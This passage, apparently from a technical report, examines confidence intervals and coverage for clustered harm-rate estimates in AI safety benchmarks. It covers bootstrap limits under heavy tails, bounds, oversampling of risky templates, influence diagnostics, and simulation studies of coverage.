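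Random variation within templates would widen the interval in the first row, but not enough to include the true ratio. With 20 conversations per template, a sample without extreme templates would contain about 10 harmful completions in 1,000 conversations. The interval would be roughly 0.004 to 0.016, and the true ratio would be more than 12 standard errors above the estimate. Intervals from the jackknife, a t quantile or the cluster bootstrap would use the same 50 harmless templates, so they would also be near 0.01, and their coverage also cannot exceed about 64%.

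Adding templates improves coverage, but not steadily. With 148 templates, the chance of sampling no extreme ones is 5% and coverage is about 95%. With 149, coverage drops to about 80%, because a sample with a single extreme template now gives an estimate of 0.023 and an upper limit of 0.0497, just below the true ratio. Variation within templates would smooth out this drop, but samples with too few extreme templates would still give intervals that are too low. With 500 templates, of which ten are extreme on average, coverage is about 93%.

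### Bounded and unbounded harm

If each conversation is scored as either harmful or not, and no template has more than 50 conversations, a cluster can add at most 50 to the numerator. Such a limit guarantees a finite variance, so the central limit theorem applies. Ordinary intervals then eventually reach 95% coverage, though this may take thousands of clusters.

Some counts have no natural maximum, such as the harmful actions of an agent that runs until somebody stops it. A common model for such data is a power law, in which the share of clusters with totals above t falls in proportion to t⁻ᵃ. If a is less than 2, the variance is infinite. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* shows that the largest cluster then still matters however many clusters the analyst collects. The paper finds that, even in unlimited samples, intervals based on 1.96 miss the true value 8.7% of the time at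 a = 1.5 and 25% of the time at a = 1.25. It also tested 31 published economics articles that used clustered standard errors and rejected finite variance in 24, though harm counts may behave differently from economic data.

The bootstrap has the same weakness. Athreya (1987), in *Bootstrap of the Mean in the Infinite Variance Case*, proves that when the variance is infinite, the bootstrap distribution of the mean approaches a random limit, not a fixed one, as the sample grows. Two teams with enormous samples from the same population could therefore get different bootstrap distributions. Hall (1990), in *Asymptotic Properties of the Bootstrap for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, traces this to a few extreme values in the sample, which determine the bootstrap distribution. *Necessary Conditions for the Bootstrap of the Mean* (1989) proves that the bootstrap is certain to work in large samples only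 if the variance is finite.

If an evaluation limits the turns or steps and the conversations per template, the count of harmful actions per template has a finite variance, so Athreya's theorem doesn't prove that the bootstrap fails. But the limits can be too high to help in practice. Suppose the count follows a power law with a = 1.5 and a minimum of 1, and a step limit caps it at 10,000. About three-quarters of the average squared count then comes from templates with more than 1,000 harmful actions, but a sample of 100 templates has only a 0.3% chance of including one.

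In a simulation by Deng and colleagues, the bootstrap's coverage converged slowly even though the variance was finite. Each user had 1 to 10 observations, and each observation was the sum of a value shared by all of that user's observations and a separate value of its own. Both values came from a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail. The target was the 95th percentile of all observations, not a ratio. Coverage was 85.5% with 100 users, 94.0% with 1,000 and 94.6% with 10,000.

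The long tail explains only part of the shortfall. Even with normal data, coverage at 100 users was 90.4%, so about half of the gap arises because a 95th percentile is hard to bootstrap from 100 clusters. The results don't transfer directly to harm rates, because a percentile depends on the order of the observations near it, whereas a ratio of totals also depends on how large the most extreme observations are.

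### What the Bahadur–Savage theorem rules out

Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, showed that a finite variance is not enough to guarantee coverage. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, restate the theorem that any method that always gives finite intervals has a worst-case coverage of zero if the analyst assumes only that the population has finite moments of every order. This assumption is stronger than finite variance.

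The reason is an extreme case of templates missing from the sample. Adding one template in a million that produces a million harmful completions per conversation would raise the true ratio by about 1, but a sample of 50 templates would have only a 1 in 20,000 chance of containing such a template. The intervals would hardly ever change, so if they were usually below 1 before, they would now nearly always miss the true ratio. Making the added templates rarer and more harmful can cause wider intervals to miss it too.

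The theorem concerns the worst-case population, so it doesn't show that intervals fail for a particular benchmark. It also doesn't apply if the analyst knows a maximum for the outcome. Romano and Wolf construct an interval for outcomes between 0 and 1 that has guaranteed coverage in samples of any size and is as short as the normal interval in large samples.

The normal and bootstrap intervals remain unreliable even when the maximum outcome is known. For outcomes between 0 and 1, their worst-case coverage is still zero, because both intervals shrink to a single point when a sample contains no harm.

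### Resampling fewer clusters

The m-out-of-n bootstrap draws m clusters in each resample, fewer than the n in the dataset, then rescales the results to the full sample size. Subsampling does the same without replacement. Both are valid under infinite variance if m grows with n but m/n approaches zero.

However, Cornea and Davidson (2012), in *A Parametric Bootstrap for Heavy Tailed Distributions*, find both methods quite unreliable unless the sample is very large. They suggest simulating from a fitted stable distribution, the type that sums of heavy-tailed data converge to. This works satisfactorily in their tests unless the tail is extremely heavy and the distribution is strongly skewed. Harm counts have a long tail on only one side, so this exception may well apply to them.

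The analyst also has to choose m. *moonboot*, an article on an R package for these methods, warns that accuracy depends on this choice and recommends the ordinary bootstrap wherever it is valid. Cavaliere, Georgiev and Taylor (2013) note in *Wild Bootstrap of the Sample Mean in the Infinite Variance Case* that subsampling gives much wider intervals than the ordinary bootstrap.

*Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* reports better results for a version that subsamples the t statistic. In simulations with 50 clusters of very unequal size, its coverage was closer to 95% than that of the jackknife, the wild cluster bootstrap or the usual standard error. But the simulated errors were symmetric, which makes the problem easier than it is for harm counts.

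Smaller resamples also omit the harmful templates more often. In the running example, 59% of resamples of five templates would omit template 10, compared with 35% of resamples of ten.

### Correcting for skewness

A skewness correction moves the interval towards the long tail. Hesterberg's version for an average, applied to the linearised residuals, is

R + standard error × [κ(1 + 2t²) ± t], where κ = skewness/(6√K).

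For the running example, κ is 0.111 and t is 2.262, so the interval is 0.048 to 0.279. The uncorrected t interval was −0.016 to 0.216. The new upper limit is more plausible, but the lower one is suspect. A 99% interval from the same data should contain the 95% interval, yet its lower limit would be higher, at 0.059. Hesterberg warns of this problem in small, skewed samples and recommends holding the limit constant beyond its turning point. The running example is almost exactly at that point.

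In simulations with exponential data, which are moderately skewed, this correction needed 220 observations to bring the error rate on each side of the interval within 10% of its intended value. The studentised bootstrap needed 101, and the percentile bootstrap needed 2,383. The first two methods are large improvements over the percentile bootstrap, but few safety benchmarks have even 100 independent templates.

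The 2018 guide by Deng and colleagues gives another skewness correction, but its formula multiplies the skewness by 6 where the standard derivation divides by 6. Code that follows the printed formula would make the correction 36 times too large.

All these methods estimate skewness from the sample. If none of the 50 templates in the earlier example is extreme, the sample has little skewness and the correction barely changes the interval.

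### Capping, trimming and reweighting

Limiting the influence of extreme clusters makes an estimate more stable but changes what it measures. Suppose an analyst caps each template in the running example at 5 harmful completions. Template 10 then contributes 5 instead of 14, the ratio falls to 0.055, and the t interval is 0.020 to 0.090. This interval is much narrower than the uncapped one and excludes the uncapped estimate of 0.10. It describes the average of capped counts, which would be a poor substitute for harm per conversation if the worst templates matter most.

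Trimming large clusters has a similar effect. If the analyst kept 20 random conversations from each of the two largest templates, the expected numbers of harmful completions in those samples would be 1 and 5.6. The ratio would be about 10.6/150, or 0.071. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* warns that trimming introduces this kind of bias whenever outcomes depend on cluster size.

The same paper proposes weighting observations by the inverse of their cluster's size. It tested this weighting by estimating a treatment effect with 50 clusters whose sizes followed a power law with a = 1. Without the weighting, the usual method rejected the true value 27% of the time instead of 5%, and the jackknife rejected it 11% of the time. With the weighting, both rates fell to about 7%.

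For a harm rate, this reweighting gives the mean of cluster ratios. It works well when a few clusters dominate because they are large, but less well when they dominate because of their harm. In the running example, template 10 accounts for 86% of the squared residuals around the pooled ratio and still 71% of the squared deviations around the mean of cluster ratios.

A cap is easier to defend if the developer chooses it in advance and names the resulting metric accurately. For example, the share of conversations with any harm caps each conversation's contribution at 1. But capping doesn't make an extreme template more likely to enter the sample. In the 50-template example, the capped ratio would be at most 0.03, and 36% of samples would still give an interval near 0.01.

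### Bounds that use a known maximum

If harm per conversation cannot exceed a maximum B, the analyst can compute an upper bound that holds for every possible distribution. For K equal-sized clusters, Hoeffding's inequality gives a one-sided 95% bound of

R + B × √(ln 20/(2K)).

The empirical Bernstein bound, in the version by Maurer and Pontil, also uses the sample variance V of the cluster ratios:

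R + √(2V × ln 40/K) + 7B × ln 40/[3(K − 1)].

The last term allows for extreme clusters that the sample missed. It shrinks as 1/K, whereas Hoeffding's margin shrinks only as 1/√K. *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* compares both bounds with Student's t and an older bound by Anderson. According to Romano and Wolf, Anderson's two-sided interval needs almost six times as much data as an efficient method when outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

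If each conversation has five turns and each turn can contain one harmful completion, B is 5. For the sample of 50 templates with no extreme ones, Hoeffding's upper bound is then 0.88 and the empirical Bernstein bound is 0.90. Both are above the true ratio of 0.05 but are too high to be useful.

Counting templates, as in the zero-event bounds, gives a better bound. Suppose the developer set a threshold of 0.10 in advance and no sampled template exceeded it. Then, with 95% confidence, at most 5.8% of all templates exceed it, and the ratio is at most 0.10 + 0.058 × 4.9 = 0.38.

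Guaranteed bounds are tight only when there are many templates and the maximum, B, is low. For yes-or-no outcomes, B is 1, and Hoeffding's margin shrinks to 0.05 at 600 templates. With 500 templates and very little variation between them, the empirical Bernstein margin would be about 0.02.

Unequal cluster sizes loosen the bound further. Fieller's method applies the t test to y − θx. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to it instead multiplies the margin by the ratio of the largest possible cluster size to the average size. In the running example, with B = 5 and at most 50 conversations per template, the bound is 4.94 harmful completions per conversation, which is almost uninformative because the logical maximum is 5.

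### Oversampling risky templates

Sampling more of the risky templates is more effective than adjusting the formula. Suppose a developer can mark 10% of the template pool as risky before testing, and this group contains all the extreme templates from the earlier example. One in five risky templates is then extreme. If the developer draws 25 of the 50 templates from the risky group, the chance of missing every extreme template falls from 36% to 0.4%.

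The estimate has to weight each group by its share of the pool. The expected harm rate is 0.408 in the risky group and 0.01 in the rest, so

0.10 × 0.408 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.0498.

Pooling the 50 templates without weights would give 0.209, four times the true ratio. With weights, the standard error is about 0.016, compared with 0.039 for a simple random sample of 50.

The gain depends on how well the developer predicts risk. If a quarter of the extreme templates were in the supposedly safe group, a sample of 25 from that group would miss all of them 87% of the time. The estimate would usually be near 0.04, with no sign of the missing harm. Failures of earlier models are an obvious guide to risk, but a new model may fail on different templates, so the developer still needs a reasonable sample from the safe group.

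The weights also require a defined pool, such as a usage log or a complete list of templates. If developers write risky templates until they have enough, nobody knows what share of the population those templates represent.

### Influence diagnostics

A reader cannot tell from an interval whether it depends on one cluster. A few additional figures, computed from the cluster totals alone, can show this.

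| Diagnostic | Running example |
|---|---|
| Largest cluster's share of conversations | 25% |
| Largest share of harmful completions | 70% |
| Largest share of squared residuals | 86% |
| Range of leave-one-out ratios | 0.040 to 0.113 |
| Effective number of clusters, from sizes alone | 3.6 to 6.9 |
| Effective number of clusters, from squared residuals | 1.3 |

With ten clusters, a single cluster can account for at most 90% of the sum of squared residuals, because the residuals sum to zero. The observed share of 86% is close to this limit.

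Cluster size alone would not reveal the problem. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* suggests that a cluster with twice the average leverage probably isn't a concern, while one with five times the average probably is. Template 10 has only 2.5 times the average.

The effective number of clusters in the table is K/(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the clusters' expected contributions to the variance, divided by their mean. The same paper computes these contributions from cluster sizes. That method gives 6.9 effective clusters if conversations are independent and 3.6 if all conversations in a template have the same error. Using the actual squared residuals instead gives 1.3, so the variance estimate depends on little more than one template.

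Disagreement between methods is another warning sign. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* advises that, when the usual t interval and the wild cluster bootstrap differ noticeably, neither should be relied on without further investigation. The gap between the percentile and studentised bootstraps in the running example is a similar warning.

None of these diagnostics can detect a harmful template that is missing from the sample. Without the extreme template, harm would look evenly spread across the other 50 and the leave-one-out range would be narrow. To see how much a missing template could matter, the developer can add a plausible extreme one to the data and recompute the ratio. Adding one template with 2 harmful completions per conversation would raise the estimate from 0.010 to 0.049. A developer who cannot rule out such a template, perhaps because an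 earlier model failed on a similar one, should report the recomputed ratio alongside the interval.

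## How often the intervals contain the true value

So far, formulas and small invented examples have suggested where each interval should fail. Four studies have measured coverage directly, three on simulated data and one on small test sets drawn from a large pool of real model results. These measurements have sampling error. A measured coverage of 95% has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points if the study used 2,000 datasets and 1 point if it used 500.

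### Simulated questions in clusters

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* simulated clustered test questions with the beta-binomial model and priors described earlier, drawing the average success rate θ from a uniform distribution and the parameter d from a Gamma(1, 1) distribution. For each of 100 values of θ, it generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions in total.

The paper compared normal, bootstrap and Bayesian intervals, each in one version that ignored the clusters and one that accounted for them. It also included the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals, which assume independent questions. Only the Bayesian interval from the clustered model had accurate coverage at all four dataset sizes. In small datasets, coverage was too low for the normal interval with Miller's clustered standard error. The paper shows these results as curves, but for independent questions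 it reports that nominal 95% normal intervals had 92.5% coverage with 100 questions.

Clustering can lower coverage much further. Suppose all the questions in a cluster succeed or fail together. With ten clusters, the probability that every question succeeds or every question fails is θ¹⁰ + (1 − θ)¹⁰, which averages 2/11, or about 18%, when θ is uniform between 0 and 1. In either case, the clustered standard error is zero and the interval is a single point, 0 or 1, that misses θ. Average coverage therefore cannot exceed 82%, however many questions each cluster contains.

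The accuracy of the Bayesian interval is to be expected, because the analysis used the same priors as the simulation. If θ and the data come from the assumed distributions, a 95% credible interval contains θ with probability 95% given any dataset, so its average coverage must be 95%. The main experiment therefore tests the computation but not the choice of prior.

An appendix tests the prior by drawing θ from other distributions, centred on 0.17, 0.5 and 0.83, while the analysis still assumes a uniform one. It also fixes θ at 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95, with 3,000 datasets for each value. The clustered Bayesian interval stayed close to nominal coverage in all these tests, and the other methods still performed poorly on small datasets. With independent questions, the wrong prior made the Bayesian intervals too wide, but this error shrank quickly as the datasets grew.

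These tests don't establish coverage at the low harm rates that matter most for safety. If θ is the share of safe replies, the lowest harm rate among the fixed values is 5%. In the main experiment, only about 1% of the simulated models had a harm rate below 1%, so even if the intervals had never contained the true value for those models, average coverage would have fallen by only about one percentage point.

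When harm is very rare, an interval can miss the true rate in every sample. After 100 independent conversations without harm, a two-sided 95% Bayesian interval with a uniform prior starts at 0.025%. If the true rate is 0.01%, the interval always lies above it, since any observed harm only raises the lower limit. This error doesn't undermine a safety claim, because the interval overstates the harm rate, and a one-sided upper limit avoids the error.

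A separate experiment in the same paper tested intervals for F1 scores on independent observations. It drew the four shares of the confusion matrix so that every combination was equally likely. Bootstrap intervals consistently fell short of nominal coverage, while Bayesian intervals stayed close to it, though their prior again matched the simulation. On average, half of the simulated cases belonged to the positive class, so the result provides little evidence about rare harms.

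The paper's remark about not knowing of any readily available frequentist method for clustered data is too pessimistic. Its clustered normal interval used a multiplier of 1.96, with no K/(K − 1) factor and no correction for leverage. CR2 and the wild cluster bootstrap, which Qiu cites as corrections for few clusters, both predate the paper by more than fifteen years. The experiment therefore compared one of the weakest cluster-robust intervals with a Bayesian model that matched the data.

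The remark is fairer for extreme rates, because none of these corrections can widen the interval when every outcome is the same.

### Ratios from 25 to 200 clusters

Hong and colleagues tested their delta-method interval on 50, 100 and 200 clusters, with 100 to 300 observations in each cluster and 2,000 datasets for each design. A hidden normal variable determined each observation's cell in the confusion matrix. Within a cluster, the correlation between these variables was either the same for all pairs or weakened with distance, so that only near neighbours resembled each other.

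The constant pattern is the better model for variants of a template, because every pair of variants is equally similar. The fading pattern suits successive steps of a long agent run. Hong and colleagues set the hidden correlation to 0.5 or 0.8, but the outcomes were much less correlated. In the balanced two-category design, the spread of the accuracy estimates implies an intraclass correlation of about 0.06 or 0.24, well below the 0.74 that Qiu found for template variants.

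The table gives coverage for the design with 20% positives and a constant hidden correlation of 0.8, and includes a supplementary test with 25 clusters. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of negatives that the classifier labels correctly.

| Metric | Robust, 25 clusters | Robust, 50 | Robust, 100 | Robust, 200 | Naive, any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.4% | 92.3% | 94.1% | 94.4% | about 32% |
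| Specificity | 91.8% | 93.3% | 94.5% | 94.3% | about 26% |
| F1 | 85.7% | 91.9% | 94.2% | 94.4% | about 25% |
| Matthews correlation | 86.7% | 91.9% | 93.6% | 94.3% | about 28% |

Adding clusters doesn't improve the coverage of naive intervals, because the naive and true standard errors shrink at the same rate. Except in the tests with rare positives described below, robust intervals contained the true value 90% to 96% of the time in every design with at least 50 clusters. In those designs that had two categories, naive coverage was 17% to 52% when the correlation was constant and at least 71% when it decreased with distance.

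With 25 clusters, coverage fell furthest below the nominal level for metrics that depend on the rarer class. Precision had the lowest coverage, 84.8%, and its average reported standard error was 85% of the actual spread of the estimates. Restoring the K/(K − 1) factor and using a t quantile would widen the interval by 7.5%, which would close less than half of the gap between the standard error and the spread.

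### One per cent positives

Hong and colleagues also reduced the share of positives to 1%. In one version, the classifier found 70% of the positives and wrongly flagged 30% of the negatives, which gives a true F1 of 4.5%. F1 then behaves much like a low harm rate, because its numerator counts rare events and its denominator is a random total of about 31% of the observations.

| Clusters | Positives, on average | Robust, constant correlation 0.5 | Robust, constant correlation 0.8 | Robust, fading correlation 0.8 | Naive, constant correlation 0.8 |
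|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 67% | 47% | 89% | 13% |
| 50 | 100 | 75% | 62% | 93% | 15% |
| 100 | 200 | 84% | 70% | 93% | 15% |
| 200 | 400 | 87% | 82% | 94% | 16% |

Even with 400 positives, many samples again give low estimates that look precise when the correlation is constant and strong, because the positives are likely to fall in a small share of the clusters. With 25 clusters and a correlation of 0.8, the average reported standard error was 2.8 percentage points, about half the actual spread of 5.7.

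A better classifier did not improve coverage. When the classifier found 80% of the positives and wrongly flagged 10% of the negatives, coverage of F1 at the stronger correlation was 41% with 25 clusters and 80% with 200. Hong and colleagues conclude that reliable intervals for such rare events may need more independent clusters.

### Ten clusters in a medical trial

Li and Wu studied as few as ten clusters, but for an estimator far more complicated than a harm rate. It estimates the effect of a treatment in a stepped-wedge trial, where whole clusters, such as hospitals, switch to the treatment at staggered dates. It uses machine learning to adjust for the roughly 28% of outcomes that are unobserved because the trial ends too early.

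Each simulated cluster had 40 people at each of seven time steps, and the intraclass correlation was about 0.05. Li and Wu computed every interval from the same estimates, on 500 datasets per design. "Sandwich" is another name for the cluster-robust standard error.

| Clusters | Sandwich | Cluster bootstrap, standard error | Cluster bootstrap, BCa | Jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87.8% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 95.0% |
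| 30 | 91.8% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 92.8% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 95.0% |
| 100 | 93.6% | not tested | not tested | 95.2% |

At ten clusters, coverage for the sandwich and the two bootstraps is too similar to rank, since each estimate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The jackknife's seven-point lead is too large to be chance. The sandwich interval already used a t quantile with K − 1 degrees of freedom, so the wider multiplier alone did not correct its low coverage. The BCa intervals used only 200 resamples, too few to estimate extreme percentiles well, so their result may understate how well the method can perform. In a second design, with an intraclass correlation of about 0.013, jackknife coverage ranged from 93.6% to 97.2%.

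The jackknife variance was 1.32 times the sandwich variance at ten clusters and 1.15 times at 100. A missing K/(K − 1) factor could explain a ratio of at most 1.11 at ten clusters and 1.01 at 100. Li and Wu attribute the gap to the part of their estimator that the linear approximation leaves out. A pooled ratio is much closer to linear, so the jackknife would probably gain less from this source. The clusters in this trial were all the same size. If they differed in size, the jackknife would gain more from its correction for leverage.

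The row for 50 clusters may contain a copying error. The bias and spread that Li and Wu report for it are identical to those in the design with the lower intraclass correlation, and the spread is too small to fit the other rows.

### Test sets drawn from real results

Simulated data may be tidier than real results, so Qiu uses a model's actual answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model, answered 20 variants of each of 250 GSM-Symbolic templates, with 64 attempts at each variant. Qiu then drew 1,000 test sets of 100 problems and counted how often each interval contained the pass@1 for the whole pool, which is the probability that a single attempt is correct. Only the number of templates changed, while the difficulty mix stayed the same.

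| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Naive interval | Cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The naive interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, although the true spread more than tripled. The cluster bootstrap did better but still missed the true score 15% of the time with ten templates. Those ten were split among three difficulty levels, three or four to a level, and resampling so few understates the variance between templates within a level by a quarter to a third.

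The figures for 50 and 100 templates somewhat overstate how well the intervals perform. Qiu treats the score for a finite pool of templates as the true value, and a test set of 50 includes 30% of the pool's templates at the hardest level. The score from such a sample varies less around the pool's score than it would around the score for all templates that could be written.

Qiu repeated the exercise with SWE-bench Verified, using the public results of 129 coding systems on 500 tasks from 12 code repositories. With test sets of 40 tasks drawn from eight repositories, the cluster bootstrap had 91% coverage. Coverage fell to 82% with four repositories, 53% with two and 0% with one. With only one repository, every resample is identical, so the interval shrinks to a point.

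Ignoring the clusters worked much better in that last case, with 83% coverage, because tasks from the same repository are only slightly alike. With a single cluster and no outside information about ρ, the naive interval is better than the bootstrap, though neither is adequate. Some of the error in these tests is bias rather than variance, because giving every repository the same chance of selection lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points.

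### Widening an interval with earlier results

A test set with few clusters contains little information about how much clusters differ, but earlier results may provide that information. Qiu's method, introduced with the corrections for few clusters, multiplies the naive standard error by √[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. The estimate of ρ can come from other templates or from earlier models' results on the same benchmark.

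For GSM-Symbolic, Qiu estimated ρ from a pilot of 40 templates derived from 15 original questions, then tested the widened intervals on templates from the other 85. The median estimate was 0.74, which multiplies the standard error by 1.32 for 50 templates, 1.99 for 20 and 2.77 for 10. Coverage rose to 93–98%. On SWE-bench, estimating ρ from ten earlier systems gave 94–95% coverage, even for test sets from a single repository.

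In the running example, the second average of cluster size is 29 conversations. A ρ of 0.15 would reproduce the delta-method standard error of 0.051. If an earlier model's results on similar templates had given ρ = 0.3, the design effect would be 9.4 and the interval would run from −0.034 to 0.234, almost the same as the jackknife interval with a t quantile. The method cannot correct for the higher harm rates in this dataset's larger clusters.

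Widening the intervals did not work for pass@16, the probability that at least one of 16 attempts is correct. The widened intervals contained the true value 85% of the time with 20 templates and only 76% with ten. Qiu suggests that the pilot may have been too small to estimate how much a non-linear score varies between templates, and that the simple formula may omit features of the sampling design that matter more for pass@16. The data cannot fully separate these two causes.

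The pilot estimates of ρ were unstable. Their median was 0.28, but they ranged from 0 to 0.61, so the multiplier for ten templates could be anywhere from 1 to 2.55. Increasing the pilot from 15 to 24 original questions raised coverage to 88% with 20 templates and 82% with ten.

This failure matters for safety because many developers report the share of prompts that produce at least one harmful reply in several attempts. That metric has the same form as pass@16, so widening its interval with a pilot estimate of ρ is risky until someone tests the method on harmful outputs.

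Even for pass@1, the borrowed ρ has to be close to the ρ of the model under test. On SWE-bench, most systems had a ρ between 0.007 and 0.073, while the typical pilot estimate was 0.037. With 20 tasks from each of two repositories, the interval for a system with a ρ of 0.073 should be widened by a factor of 1.55, but the pilot estimate would widen it by only 1.31. Coverage would then fall to about 90% if the scores are roughly normal. Qiu warns that neither benchmark shows that one model's ρ can be used for another.

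The pilot must also be separate from the test. The three difficulty levels of GSM-Symbolic reuse the same 100 original questions, so when Qiu first split the templates within each level, most of the pilot's questions reappeared in the test pool at another level. After a proper split, the results for pass@1 barely changed, but coverage for pass@16 with ten templates fell from 80% to 76%. Jailbreak benchmarks that transform a list of seed requests can overlap in the same way, so developers should split them by seed.

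### The results side by side

| Study and metric | Clusters | Interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, success rate | 3 to 100 questions, in clusters | Normal, clustered standard error | Too low in small datasets |
| | | Bayesian, clustered model | Close to 95% |
| Hong and colleagues, classifier metrics | 50 to 200 | Delta method | 90–96% |
| F1 and Matthews correlation, 1% positives, constant correlation | 25 | Delta method | 41–70% |
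| | 200 | Delta method | 80–90% |
| Li and Wu, treatment effect | 10 | Sandwich or cluster bootstrap | 86–88% |
| | 10 | Jackknife | 95% |
| Qiu, pass@1 on GSM-Symbolic | 50, 20, 10 | Cluster bootstrap | 97%, 93%, 85% |
| | 50, 20, 10 | Naive, widened with pilot ρ | 93–98% |
| pass@16 on GSM-Symbolic | 20, 10 | Naive, widened with pilot ρ | 85%, 76% |
| pass@1 on SWE-bench | 8, 4, 2, 1 | Cluster bootstrap | 91%, 82%, 53%, 0% |
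| | 8, 4, 2, 1 | Naive, widened with pilot ρ | 94–95% |

The number of clusters alone is a poor guide to coverage. Intervals from 200 clusters with rare, strongly correlated positives had lower coverage than intervals from 25 clusters with common positives. A rule such as "at least 50 clusters" is therefore safe only when many of the clusters contain positives.

### Rare harm, random denominators and dominant clusters

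None of the four studies tested harmful outputs, and none used counts that can exceed one per conversation. Hong and colleagues came closest, with 1% positives, but the denominator of F1 was large in every sample. A denominator that counts only finished tasks, by contrast, can be close to zero.

Suppose, for example, that an agent finishes tasks from only 30% of templates, and the attack succeeds in 10% of those. Only 3% of templates add anything to the numerator, so with ten templates, about 74% of samples contain no successful attack (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74). For those samples, the delta method, the jackknife and the cluster bootstrap give an interval of 0 to 0 or no interval, so their coverage cannot exceed 26%. The developer would need 99 templates to reduce the chance of such a sample below 5%.

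These designs also lack dominant clusters. With 25 clusters of 100 to 300 observations, the largest typically holds about 6% of the data, compared with 25% for template 10 in the running example. Li and Wu used clusters of equal size, as did Qiu within each test set. Hong and colleagues also gave every simulated cluster the same expected outcomes, whatever its size. Deng and colleagues let the success rate rise with cluster size, but they used 1,000 clusters.

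None of the four studies measured the coverage of CR2 with Satterthwaite degrees of freedom, Fieller's interval, the studentised bootstrap or the wild cluster bootstrap. The Fieller results given earlier come from independent observations. The case for using these methods on harm rates therefore depends on theory and on simulations of other problems.

A developer with results on several hundred templates could fill much of this gap with Qiu's design. The developer would treat those templates as the population, draw many small test sets from them, and count how often each type of interval contains the harm rate of the whole pool. This test would reflect the benchmark's own cluster sizes and concentration of harm, but it would not account for harmful templates missing from the pool.
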